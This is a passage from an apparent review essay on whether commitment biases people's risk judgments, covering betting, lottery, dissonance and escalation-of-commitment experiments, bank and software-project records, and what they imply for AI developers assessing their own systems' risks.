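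Senate races in presidential years could also attract more publicity, which alone might divide opinion. The researchers split the sample by how much each person's likelihood of voting should depend on the type of election year. The extra gap was 2.4 points in the half whose turnout should vary most and 1.7 points in the other half. A difference in this direction would be expected if voting were responsible, but it was not statistically significant.

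None of these results shows that voting made anyone less accurate, because no later event can establish the correct rating of a president on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had been old enough to vote might even have rated him more accurately than those who had been too young.

### Whether the change lasts

Elinder tested whether the effect lasts until the next election, using the same voting-age comparison but measuring opinions in the weeks before that election. His main data came from Sweden, where 79 to 89 percent of first-time voters turned out, so an effect of voting should have been easier to detect than in the United States. Swedes rated the prime minister's party from 0 to 10, and the table below converts these ratings to a 100-point scale. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

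| Study | When people gave their opinions | People | Extra gap among those previously eligible | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullainathan and Washington, United States | Two years after the election | 554 | 9.9 points | 2.3 to 17.4 |
| Elinder, United States | Just before the next election | 632 | 1.8 points | −5.4 to 9.1 |
| Elinder, Sweden | Just before the next election | 556 | −1.3 points | −8.0 to 5.5 |

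Elinder found no significant effect in either country. The two American estimates differ by 8 points, but each is so uncertain that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance, so they do not establish that the effect faded. The Swedish result is harder to reconcile with a lasting effect as large as the one Mullainathan and Washington found. But Swedes vote for parties, which may be a weaker commitment than voting for a person, and Elinder had no Swedish data from two years after an election to show whether there was an effect then.

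He suggests that an effect might disappear either because it fades gradually or because people admit their mistake when they are about to vote again. He cannot tell from his data which is right. The second explanation would fit dissonance theory, since a voter can freely switch parties at the next election and no longer needs to defend the old choice. An AI founder has no scheduled chance to switch and would still lose a lot by abandoning the company, so a bias that disappears in voters could persist in founders.

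## Controlled experiments on whether choosing raises confidence

Studies of bettors and voters rely on choices people were going to make anyway. In an experiment, researchers can decide who gets to choose, what evidence participants see and when participants state their confidence. The results conflict. People who bet on simulated horse races grew more confident in their horse, but people who picked a box in a lottery did not come to think their box was more likely to win.

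### Simulated horse races

Brownstein ran three online experiments, which produced 90, 291 and 411 usable sets of answers. Before hearing about any bet, participants studied charts showing four horses' odds, past races and jockeys, then rated each horse's chance of winning from 1 (slight) to 15 (excellent). In the basic version, Brownstein then gave them $2 in virtual money to bet on a race, with any winnings paid as extra tickets in a $200 lottery. The race had the same four horses under new names and in a new order, so people could not just repeat their earlier ratings. They rated the horses twice more, placed a bet and rated them a final time. To discourage people from privately deciding early, the instructions warned that a horse might be injured or the odds might change.

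Ratings of the chosen horse rose both before and after the bet in all three experiments, while ratings of the other horses did not change significantly. Brownstein's test statistics imply that the rise after betting was small to moderate, at about 0.26 standard deviations of people's individual changes in the first experiment and 0.42 and 0.44 in the two larger ones. In the first experiment, people whose horse lost still rated its original chances higher than they had at the start.

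The third experiment varied what participants expected to do after the first rating. The table shows the share of people who rated their eventual choice above every other horse.

| What people expected to do | First rating | Second rating | Third rating | After the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rate horses | 25% | 29% | 43% | 76% |
| Say which horse they would bet on | 33% | 54% | 62% | 77% |
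| Bet for lottery tickets | 43% | 49% | 62% | 80% |
| Bet for lottery tickets and cash | 50% | 55% | 63% | 85% |
| Bet for lottery tickets, after a reminder about regret | 36% | 55% | 70% | 83% |

Brownstein concludes that people bolster more when more is at stake, but his evidence for this is weak. In the third experiment, people who would later bet for prizes rated their eventual choice higher from the first rating, before the groups' instructions differed. He suggests they were more likely to stick with an early favourite, which is different from growing more confident in it. In the second experiment, ratings rose more steeply among people betting for prizes, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither cash nor the reminder about regret increased bolstering further, perhaps because people seldom rated any horse above 12 before the bet.

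The experiments do not establish that expertise made people more prone to bolstering. Brownstein counted people as experts if they had bet on at least 20 races and said they knew quite a lot about betting. Experts rated their chosen horse further above the others than novices did. However, his test compared the average size of this gap, not how much it grew, and experts may see larger differences between horses in the same charts. The published version, *Bias at the racetrack* (Brownstein, Read and Simon, 2004), accordingly says that "predecision preference" increased with expertise and importance. Expertise did not protect people from bolstering, though, since experts' ratings of their chosen horse did rise before the bet.

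It is also unclear how much of the rise after betting came from the bet itself. Participants could study the charts again just before they bet. Someone who noticed then that a horse had been running faster lately would bet on it and rate it higher because of its speed, not because of the bet. Among people who had expected only to rate horses, the share who rated their eventual choice highest rose from 43 percent before the bet to 76 percent after it. Either betting changed their minds or many of them reconsidered just before they bet. Assigning some people a horse at random would have helped separate these explanations.

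### Lottery numbers and identical boxes

Later researchers made that comparison using lotteries, to test the illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer made famous in 1975. People who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people given one at random wanted $1.96. Many psychologists took this as evidence that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win. But people may also have asked for more because they liked the picture on the ticket they picked, or feared they would regret selling a winning ticket.

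Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, reported 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, some people chose their lottery numbers and others were assigned theirs at random. Those who chose were no more confident than the others and bet no more money.

The researchers then checked whether people's bets were sensitive enough to reveal a difference. They gave six numbers different chances of winning, from 10 to 60 percent, and told participants about the differences, so choosing was a real advantage. Choosers bet an average of 25 cents out of 50, compared with 20 cents for people with assigned numbers. When every number had the same 35 percent chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

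Choosing appeared to raise confidence when the researchers asked for probabilities. In one experiment, participants saw three identical-looking boxes and learned that one contained a $1 bonus. Those who chose a box gave it an average 35.6 percent chance of holding the bonus, while those who were assigned one gave it 32.1 percent. Similar gaps appeared with two and four boxes.

Such a gap can appear even when choosing changes nobody's mind, because people may choose a box they already favored. For example, 80 of 100 people might think every box has a one-in-three chance, while the other 20 give the middle box 50 percent and the other two boxes 25 percent each. If people choose, those 20 take the middle box, and the average estimate for one's own box is 0.8 × 33.3 + 0.2 × 50, or 36.7 percent. If a computer assigns the boxes, the 20 get the middle box a third of the time, and the average is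 33.3 percent. Choosers therefore appear more confident by 3.3 percentage points.

To find out which explanation was right, Klusowski and colleagues ran two further experiments in which they randomly assigned people to give estimates before any selection, after choosing a box or after being given one. They compared the groups' estimates for the box each person considered most likely to win, whether or not it was theirs. This estimate should be higher among people who have just chosen if choosing inflates confidence, whereas it should be about the same in every group if choosing only reveals an earlier hunch.

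Monson, James and colleagues repeated the second of these experiments with 3,064 people in the United States (*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, 2024). Participants knew that each box had an equal chance, and their three estimates had to add up to 100 percent. The researchers counted estimates as unequal if any was below 33 or above 34 percent.

| Experiment and measure | Before selection | After choosing a box | After receiving a box |
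|---|---|---|---|
| Klusowski and colleagues, experiment 16: average estimate for the favourite box | 39.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% |
| Klusowski and colleagues, experiment 17: average estimate for the favourite box | 38.0% | 37.3% | 40.6% |
| Monson and colleagues: people with unequal estimates | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.2% |

Choosing did not raise the estimate for the favourite box in either experiment, and Monson and colleagues found almost the same share of unequal estimates in all three groups. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data fitted "no effect" better than "some effect" by a factor of 50 when choosers were compared with people who had received a box, and by a factor of 22 when they were compared with people asked before selection. The confidence intervals are consistent with choice raising the share of people with unequal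 estimates to about 26 percent, but not much higher.

Their measure would miss a person who already favoured a box and became more confident in it after choosing it. Klusowski and colleagues' measure would detect this, so the two sets of results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

People's hunches were more closely related to superstition. Monson and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as the claim that horoscopes are right too often to be a coincidence. Each extra point on this superstition scale was associated with about 9 percent higher odds of giving unequal estimates.

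Choice can also make people look overoptimistic when each of their estimates is unbiased. Klusowski and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, which showed that people tend to choose options they already overestimate. The same could happen if an AI company compared three designs, each with a true risk of 10 percent, and each estimate was equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, independently of the others. The company builds the design with the lowest estimate. All three estimates are 15 percent only one time in eight, so the average estimate for the chosen design is 7/8 × 5 + 1/8 × 15, or 6.25 percent. This resembles the winner's curse, except that the selection is among one company's options instead of among rival companies. On average, the company already underestimates the chosen design's risk before committing to it.

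### Liking and attitudes after a choice

A similar problem affected decades of research on cognitive dissonance. Starting in 1956, psychologists asked people to rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two of them, and then judge them all again. People usually moved the chosen object up and the rejected one down, and researchers took this as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences.

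In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that this pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imperfect, and researchers usually ask people to choose between two objects that those people rated about equally. Suppose a woman would normally give a toaster 7 out of 10 and a hairdryer 6, but she looks at the toaster carelessly and gives both 6. Because the ratings are equal, the researchers ask her to choose between the two. She takes the toaster, and next time she gives it her usual 7. It looks as if choosing the toaster made her like it more, although she preferred it all along.

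Some researchers compared choosers with people who made no choice, but this did not solve the problem. The researchers typically excluded choosers who picked the object they had ranked lower, about a quarter of choosers on average. The comparison group still included people who would have picked their lower-ranked object. Excluding such people from only one group made choosers' preferences look firmer.

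Chen and Risen added a group who ranked the objects twice before choosing. The chosen object still rose between the rankings, though the choice could not have caused this. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm*, say the rise was only nominally larger among people who chose after the first ranking and before the second, which they consider weak support for dissonance theory.

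Selinger and Tapp also proved that the artefact disappears if everyone chooses between the same two objects, regardless of how they first ranked them. If a person's preferences are stable, their first and second rankings are random draws from the same distribution. Swapping the rankings would therefore leave the expected change the same, but it would also reverse its sign, so the expected change must be zero. The same reasoning applies to a choice among four fixed horses, so Brownstein's results do not have this flaw, though they remain open to the objection that people reconsidered just before they bet.

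Later experiments that corrected the flaw still found an effect. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such experiments, with 2,191 participants. Choosing changed preferences by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the researchers found no sign that the effect appeared only because negative results went unpublished.

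This is good evidence that people come to like what they choose, but the experiments that Enisman and colleagues combined did not test whether people also come to think it safer. Brownstein cites work by Paul Slovic and colleagues, who found that people who see more benefit in something also tend to see less risk in it. So if choosing a design makes developers like it more, their estimate of its dangers might fall too.

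Researchers have had less success with another common dissonance experiment, in which people write an essay arguing against their own opinion. Some are told that writing it is voluntary, and others are instructed to write it. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group will change their opinion more, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote. A 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper found a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations, but it had only ten people in each group.

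Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran a version of that experiment with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They found no significant difference between the volunteers and those who were simply instructed. However, people who argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended than did people who wrote about a neutral topic.

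This result casts doubt on Kunda's conclusion from earlier experiments that people change their attitudes only when they act freely. If arguing for a position can change someone's mind whether or not they volunteered, an employee whose manager tells them to argue that a model is safe could be as prone to bias as the founder. Writing an essay makes people think of arguments for one side, and some of those arguments may persuade them, so the cause need not be dissonance.

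### Planning and personal risk

Taylor and Gollwitzer measured perceived risk more directly than the dissonance researchers did, and found that planners saw less risk to themselves than deliberators. They also tested 22 students who did neither task, and their scores typically fell between those of the two groups. This suggests that the gap arose both because planning made people more optimistic and because deliberating made them more pessimistic. The comparison is rough because these 22 students answered together in a classroom, while the others took part individually.

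Mood may also have contributed. Students who thought about an unresolved problem ended up in a worse mood, and people who feel low may see misfortune as more likely, even if indecision itself doesn't affect how they judge risk.

An earlier experiment by Gollwitzer and Kinney measured people's sense of control. Participants chose whether to press a button and then watched whether a light came on, though the button had no effect. When the light came on often, participants who had been planning a project concluded that they were controlling it, while those who had been weighing up a decision did not. An AI team that has moved on to planning could similarly overestimate how much its safeguards contributed to a run without accidents.

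In a later test with 114 high-school students, planners were again more optimistic about their own risks (Keller and Gollwitzer, 2018, *The influence of mindsets on risk perception and risk-taking behavior*). This supports the original finding but is not an independent replication, because Gollwitzer worked on both studies.

### Plain odds and ambiguous evidence

Choosing may raise confidence only when people have ambiguous evidence to reinterpret, which would explain why the horse-race and box experiments had different results. Someone who bets on a horse can decide that a muddy track caused its last defeat, but someone who picks one of three identical boxes, knowing that each has an equal chance, has nothing to reinterpret. The corrected free-choice experiments also fit this explanation, because there are many reasons to like or dislike an object. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021),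 a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk, fits too, since it found no evidence that the act of choosing changes preferences.

Other results are harder to explain as people reinterpreting evidence. At the Canadian fair, for example, confidence rose even though the games were pure chance and gave visitors no evidence to reinterpret. That study deserves less weight than the lottery experiments because its researchers did not randomly assign who would choose.

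Klusowski and colleagues also tried lotteries with unknown odds. In one, they told 399 people only that between one and five of six numbers would win. Choosers bet an average of 27 cents and the others 26 cents. A second lottery of this kind, with 400 people, also showed no effect. Unclear odds are therefore not enough for choice to raise confidence. But people in these lotteries had too little information, rather than information they could interpret in more than one way, such as a record of each number's past performance.

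The essay experiment is a more serious problem. Opinions on a public issue are open to interpretation, yet people who volunteered to write did not change their minds more than people who were told to. The ambiguity of the evidence may therefore matter less than whether someone has had to build a case for one side. Participants in the box experiments never had to do that, but a person who studies racing charts to pick a winner may do it without being asked.

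The explanation also came after the results it is meant to explain. To test it directly, researchers could give everyone Brownstein's charts, let half of them choose a horse, and assign horses to the rest at random. Everyone would estimate the chances of all four horses. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with plainly stated odds instead of the charts. If the explanation is right, choosing would raise confidence only among people with the charts. The nearest existing evidence comes from the two expert-witness experiments, which gave people ambiguous evidence, but their results conflicted and they assigned sides at random instead of letting participants choose.

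Estimating the risk from AI is more like studying racing charts than choosing among boxes. Developers have test results, incident reports and theoretical arguments, but nobody can tell them the true odds. They spend years on their work, whereas participants in the box experiments spent a few minutes on a single choice with a dollar at stake. Monson and colleagues caution that choice might affect people's estimates if they spent more time on a task or cared more about it. The lottery results are therefore weak evidence that developers are immune to the effect.

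Some of the evidence in a developer's risk estimate is much less ambiguous than the rest. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 990 of 1,000 tests, few people would dispute the count, but it is much harder to say whether the model would refuse as often outside a test. If ambiguity does make people more prone to bias, committed developers and outsiders should agree about how many tests a model passed but disagree about how safe the model is.

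## Experiments on persisting with a failing project

A company building advanced AI will eventually get bad news, such as a failed safety test or an accident, and have to decide whether to carry on. Psychologists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to invest in an imaginary company. In several experiments, people put more money into a failing project if they had chosen it themselves. Far fewer experiments measured what those people believed about the project.

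### Staw's two divisions

Barry Staw ran the best-known of these experiments, published in 1976, with 240 business students at the University of Illinois. The students read about a company with falling profits and $10 million to spend on research and development. All of the money had to go to either its consumer division or its industrial division. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that a previous financial officer had chosen it.

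The students then saw the results for the next five years. In the first version, the funded division returned to profit and the other kept declining. In the second, the funded division did worse and the other improved. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured escalation of commitment by how much of it went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

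Students who had chosen a division and then watched it fail gave it an average of $13.07 million, nearly two-thirds of the new money. Those who had inherited a failing division gave it $3.64 million less. When the division had done well, students who had chosen it gave it only $0.83 million more than those who had inherited it. Staw's self-justification theory predicts this pattern, because only people who made a bad decision have a mistake to justify.

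Even students who had not made the first decision gave slightly more to a failing division than to a successful one. They may have thought a division in trouble needed research money more. If so, a large investment did not always mean that the student expected the division to do well.

### Two attempts to repeat the experiment

In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave Staw's scenario to Polish speakers and analysed answers from 365 of them. People who had made the first decision invested about as much as people who had inherited it, whether the results were good or bad. Participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones. The researchers call this last result consistent with Staw's, but Staw's students gave more to failing divisions.

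In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) registered their plan and then tested 400 American adults. Responsibility affected the results, but not in the way Staw's theory predicts. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants gave to the division funded first.

| Who made the first decision, and how it turned out | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
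|---|---|---|
| The participant, bad results | $13.07 million | $8.41 million |
| Someone else, bad results | $9.43 million | $6.99 million |
| The participant, good results | $9.18 million | $11.49 million |
| Someone else, good results | $8.35 million | $9.02 million |

Averaged over good and bad results, the Americans who had made the first decision invested about $1.95 million more than those who had not. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people in the same group differ from one another, gives an effect size that can be compared across studies. The standard deviation here was about $4.8 million, so the effect size is about 0.41. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had made the first decision would have invested more about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if responsibility made no difference.

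Dhanda and colleagues count this as support for self-justification, but that theory predicts a larger effect of responsibility after failure. In their data the effect was $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones. That difference could easily be chance. However, Staw found that the effect was $2.81 million larger after failure, and the new data are hard to reconcile with it being more than about $0.8 million larger. People may favour whatever they chose, even when they have no failure to justify.

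The $1.42 million gap after bad results matters most for escalation. With about 100 people in each group, it would narrowly pass the usual test of statistical significance on its own, but not after a correction for comparing all four groups. On average, even the people responsible for a failing division gave it less than half of the new money, so they were moving away from their first choice, though less than other people were.

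The results of the two replications also differ. The Polish test statistic implies that responsibility had an effect of only about 0.02 standard deviations, in one direction or the other, and chance would seldom produce such a large gap between the two results in studies of this size. Both teams ran their studies online, whereas Staw's students filled in paper forms on campus. Białek and colleagues also translated the materials and excluded 60 people who finished in under 200 seconds or took more than 3,000.

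Staw asked students who made the first decision to explain it in writing. The Polish team also dropped this step, because it might improve people's memory of the material. Writing the explanation could have made students more attached to the division they had picked, much as writing an essay moved people towards the position they defended in the dissonance experiments. That would explain the missing effect in Poland, but nobody has compared the two versions with everything else held equal.

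A second test by Dhanda and colleagues also found no effect of responsibility. They asked 568 people to imagine waiting at a bus stop with a $10 bet that the bus would come soon. In the scenario, some had started the bet themselves and others had taken it over from a friend. Both groups were about equally willing to continue, although the 2007 study that inspired the test's design had reported a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations. Among participants who expected to find out whether the bus had come in time even if they withdrew, those who had started the bet expected more regret if they continued and lost. They also expected more regret if they withdrew and the bus then arrived, so regret gave them reasons both to stop and to continue.

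### Other causes of persistence

Responsibility is only one possible cause of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis combining the results of earlier studies, describes more than 35 years of research with a variety of explanations and many suspected causes. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) found in an experiment with 257 undergraduates that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary for it.

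People's preferences may explain the effect of responsibility. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) points out that people who choose a project usually prefer it, while those who inherit one are a mixture of supporters and doubters. Suppose supporters of the consumer division would give it $12 million and doubters would give it $6 million. Everyone who chose it is a supporter, so their average is $12 million. If half of those who inherited it are doubters, their average is $9 million. The difference in who is in each group accounts for the whole $3 million gap, even though the gap looks like an effect of responsibility.

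In two experiments, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people who inherited a project they preferred invested about as much as people who had chosen it. Once the researchers took preferences into account, responsibility for the choice had no further effect. This is the same kind of selection effect that made people who picked a lottery box look overconfident. The result does not rule out a role for commitment, because choosing a project could strengthen someone's preference for it.

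If people persist with a project because they prefer it, a board that replaces an AI company's founder with an equally enthusiastic successor should expect the successor to persist just as long. Experiments on handing a decision to someone else have not settled the question. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the result of a 2022 test by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed.

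Skill with numbers did not seem to help either. Białek and colleagues gave participants a short numeracy test and three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and neither score predicted how people invested. But participants did not escalate on average, so the experiment was a poor test of whether such skills prevent escalation.

Most of this research has used imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* reports that almost no experiments with real consequences have tested the effect of responsibility. In one exception, *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) adapted Staw's idea to the standard methods of experimental economics. They found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the original investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss.

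People can also act differently in practice than they do in an imaginary case. Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which having already spent more made participants more willing to continue in hypothetical scenarios, but made the same participants less willing to continue in a task that measured their behaviour. The size of the effect in Staw's scenario is therefore a poor guide to what an AI company would do with billions of real dollars.

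### Persisting without believing

Two managers could each put another $13 million into a failing product for different reasons. One might think the product has a 60 percent chance of recovering. The other might put the chance at 10 percent but expect to be fired if the company cancels it. Staw's experiment would record the same escalation for both, though only the first manager is optimistic. Similarly, if a developer keeps training a model after a safety failure, the decision doesn't show whether its leaders have lowered their risk estimate or are going ahead despite a high one.

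Staw's theory and prospect theory are the two most prominent explanations of escalation, or persisting with a failing project. According to prospect theory, a general account of how people treat gains and losses, people take bigger risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, note that both theories describe people who realise how bad their situation is. They wanted to know whether some people persist because they fail to realise it.

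People committed to a failing project might look mainly for good news, or they might look at everything but judge the good news less critically. A widely cited 1987 study by Conlon and Parks seemed to show a biased search. People responsible for a failure preferred information about the project's past, which the researchers interpreted as an attempt to justify the decision. But each group had only 12 people, and the most popular item was a report on why earlier projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone trying to make a good decision would want to read.

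Schultze and colleagues found no sign of a biased search for information in three experiments. In the second, 204 students in Germany could read up to six of twelve expert reports on a failing division, half of which recommended further investment. Those who had chosen the division picked about as many unfavourable reports as favourable ones. The researchers had tried to make bias more likely by telling them that their photo and decisions would appear in a conference presentation.

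The next two experiments tested how people judged what they read. In the third, 164 students chose four of eight reports, and in the fourth, 204 students each received two reports for further investment and two against. Both groups rated each report's credibility, its relevance and its author's expertise from 0 to 10, then decided how much of €20 million to put into the division.

Schultze and colleagues measured bias by comparing these ratings with those of other students who had no investment decision to make. A positive score means a participant rated favourable reports higher than those students did, or unfavourable reports lower.

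| | Chose the division | Inherited the division |
|---|---|---|
| Third experiment: bias score | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Third experiment: new investment | €11.48 million | €8.66 million |
| Fourth experiment: bias score | 0.17 | −0.31 |
| Fourth experiment: new investment | €10.05 million | €7.74 million |

The two groups' ratings differed by less than half a point on the 0-to-10 scale in each experiment, but people who gave the favourable reports higher ratings also invested more. When the researchers controlled for the ratings, the link between responsibility and investment weakened by about a third in the third experiment and by nearly two-fifths in the fourth. By this calculation, the difference in ratings accounts for roughly €0.9 million of the extra investment in each experiment and leaves most of it unexplained.

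Participants could also have decided to invest first and then adjusted their ratings to match. The fourth experiment tested this by including both strong reports and deliberately weak ones, such as a case for investing that cited the markets of Mongolia and Tibet. Participants invested €9.76 million on average when the favourable reports were strong and €7.50 million when they were weak, so the reports did influence their decisions. It is less certain that the small difference in ratings between the two groups also affected investment. Someone who already liked the division might have both rated its supporters more highly and invested more, in which case the calculation overstates the effect of the ratings.

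Participants were biased in how they weighed the evidence, but they could still recognise good arguments. Of the 98 who received strong reports on one side and weak ones on the other, 85 percent rated the strong ones higher. Kunda also found this ability in readers who had a reason to reject a caffeine study.

It is less clear which group was biased. In the third experiment, students who had inherited the division rated the reports much as uninvolved students did, while those who had chosen it rated them more favourably. In the fourth, those who had chosen the division rated the reports much as uninvolved students did, while those who had inherited it were significantly more negative. Schultze and colleagues suggest that the uninvolved students' ratings were slightly tilted against investment, and that correcting for this would bring the results into line with the third experiment. Their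 correction assumes that the reports for and against investment were equally good. Without that assumption, the fourth experiment gives as much reason to think that those who inherited the division were too pessimistic as that those who chose it were too optimistic.

The experiments also do not establish that choosing the division caused the difference in ratings. Schulz-Hardt argues that nearly all the choosers preferred the division they chose, and that some would have judged the reports just as favourably if someone else had picked it. To separate the effect of choosing from the effect of preference, researchers could record everyone's preference at the start and then compare choosers only with inheritors who had the same preference.

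Other studies suggest that past involvement can affect judgments as well as spending. Schultze and colleagues cite two, from 1982 and 1988, in which people who had selected a job applicant later rated that person's poor performance more favorably than people who had not. Meyers, Białek and colleagues found in *Wronging past rights* (2019) that people considered an action more morally acceptable when someone had already invested in it. A developer's staff might similarly come to see a risk as more acceptable without thinking it less likely, which would affect their decisions but not their risk estimates.

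None of these measures is a risk estimate. Someone can find an expert's report credible and still doubt that the division will recover. A more direct experiment would ask people to estimate the probability of recovery privately, before and after they learned of the failure, and would reward accuracy. If those who chose the division invested more than others but gave the same probabilities, greater confidence in recovery would not explain their extra investment. If they also gave higher probabilities than people who inherited the decision but had initially preferred the same division, that would support the claim that commitment changes beliefs.

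### When carrying on makes sense

A person can persist after bad news without being biased. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes two opposite mistakes: giving up too early on something that would have worked, and continuing too long with something futile. Most escalation experiments have no correct amount to invest, as Schultze and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers compare people who made the first decision with people who did not. If the two groups invest different amounts, at least one has made a mistake, but it could be the group that invested less.

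A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can get back. Suppose a company plans a product that will earn $20 million if it works and nothing if it fails. Development costs $10 million and the final stage costs another $4 million. The company should start only if the chance of success is above 70 percent, because it must spend $14 million for a chance at $20 million. It estimates the chance at 80 percent and begins.

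After the company has spent the $10 million, bad test results reduce its chance of success to 30 percent. It would not have started the project at those odds, but it should still finish, because the remaining $4 million buys a 30 percent chance of $20 million, which is worth $6 million on average. Stopping would be better only if the chance fell below 20 percent. An outsider who sees the company continue after this setback might suspect escalation, but its managers have made no error and have lowered their estimate as they should.

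It would be the sunk-cost fallacy to continue at 10 percent because stopping would "waste" the first $10 million, since the final stage costs $4 million and is worth only $2 million on average. Białek and colleagues cite a finding that doctors continued an unsuccessful treatment that they would not have started with another patient who had identical symptoms. The doctors seem to have treated past effort as a reason in itself to continue, although the treatment's failure so far was, if anything, a reason to expect less from it.

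Past spending can still matter because of what it achieved. In the example, the $10 million reduced the cost of finishing from $14 million to $4 million. The staff may also have learned how to fix the problem, which could justify a higher estimate than an outsider would give. Staw's students had no such experience, but the staff of an AI company do. An outside critic could therefore dismiss a well-founded estimate as biased, while the staff could trust a biased one because they think it comes from their experience.

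It can even make sense to spend money on a project that is currently expected to lose money, if the spending will show whether to continue. Suppose the final stage costs $4 million and now has a 15 percent chance of earning $20 million, so it would lose $1 million on average. For another $1 million, the company can run a trial that reveals for certain whether the product will work, and then spend the $4 million only if the trial succeeds. This gives the company a 15 percent chance of gaining $16 million, which is worth $2.4 million, or $1.4 million after paying for the trial. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information, option value.

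The trial is worthwhile only if the company will stop the project when the trial fails. If the managers would find a reason to continue anyway, the company pays for information it does not use. An AI developer can make a similar case for training a model further to test whether its safeguards work, provided that the developer can still stop afterwards and that the training itself cannot cause the harm being investigated.

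These calculations also assume that the decision-maker bears the whole loss. An AI company would keep much of the profit from a successful system, while people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Continuing could therefore be worth the risk for the company but not for everyone else, even if the company's risk estimate were accurate.

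## Records of organisations that persisted

Organisations with money and lives at stake also leave records of what they did after bad news. Researchers have compared large numbers of banks, software projects and corporate acquisitions, but these records mostly show what people did and give only indirect evidence of what they believed. The Space Shuttle programme is an exception because its managers and engineers gave very different numerical estimates of the same danger, and later flights gave a good indication of whose estimates were closer.

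### Bank loans under new managers

When a bank expects borrowers to default, it sets money aside as a provision, which is a kind of risk estimate because it puts a figure on expected losses. When the bank gives up on repayment, it writes the loan off. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years. They predicted that banks would admit to more bad loans after senior managers left, because the replacements had no past decisions to defend.

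Executive turnover predicted both provisions and write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, which is evidence against the reverse explanation, that bad loans led to executives losing their jobs.

The result fits Staw's self-justification theory, but the old managers may have known the loans were bad and kept quiet to protect their bonuses. New managers also have a reason to recognise every loss at once, since their predecessors will get the blame and later profits will look better. A worried board might also hire new managers to clean up the books. In all these cases, provisions would rise without anyone changing their mind about the loans.

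Researchers could compare loan-loss provisions with the amounts borrowers eventually failed to repay. If those losses matched the new managers' provisions and exceeded the old managers', the old provisions were too low. Researchers would still need private estimates or internal documents to tell whether the old managers believed their own figures.

### Software projects that auditors wanted to stop

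For *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) sent questionnaires to 2,231 American information systems auditors, and 579 replied. They chose auditors because project managers might be reluctant to discuss their own failures. A project counted as escalated if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources past the point when the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it.

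The researchers estimated how common escalation was from the answers of 361 auditors who had at least three years' experience and had worked on at least five projects. On average, these auditors said that 1.92 of their last five projects (38 percent) had escalated. They put the share at 30 percent over their whole careers and 38 percent across the industry. Escalation lasted 21 months on average.

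The researchers randomly assigned auditors to describe either an escalated project or one that went smoothly. Of the 243 escalated projects, 23 percent were completed and successful, compared with 84 percent of the 91 smooth ones. Among projects that went over budget, the average overrun was 156 percent for escalated projects and 18 percent for smooth ones.

These gaps do not measure the harm done by persisting, because the smooth projects were ones the auditor had never wanted to stop. A fairer comparison would be with equally troubled projects that were stopped. An auditor's doubts also did not always mean a project would fail, since 23 percent succeeded, although some of those may have succeeded only because managers eventually redirected them.

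Desai and Chulkov (2009), in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, doubt that so many projects continued because of irrational errors. Suppose a company can choose between a safe technology and a risky one that would be far more valuable if it worked. It can make sense to try the risky one first and return to the safe one if it fails. Such a company will often continue after bad news, and a strict stopping rule could end a project that would have succeeded.

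Keil and colleagues also distinguish the "mum effect", in which staff hide bad news from their superiors, from the "deaf effect", in which superiors hear bad news but discount it. A chief executive whose staff hide failed tests can make a low risk estimate in good faith and without bias. If staff at AI companies also hide bad news, leaders could see less danger than their engineers do because they hear less about it.

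The survey also measured attitudes, but only as the auditors reported them. Remarks such as "we have come too far to quit now" distinguished escalated projects from smooth ones better than signs of self-justification did, correctly classifying over 70 percent of each kind. The auditors recalled these remarks after they knew how the projects had gone, which may have affected their memories.

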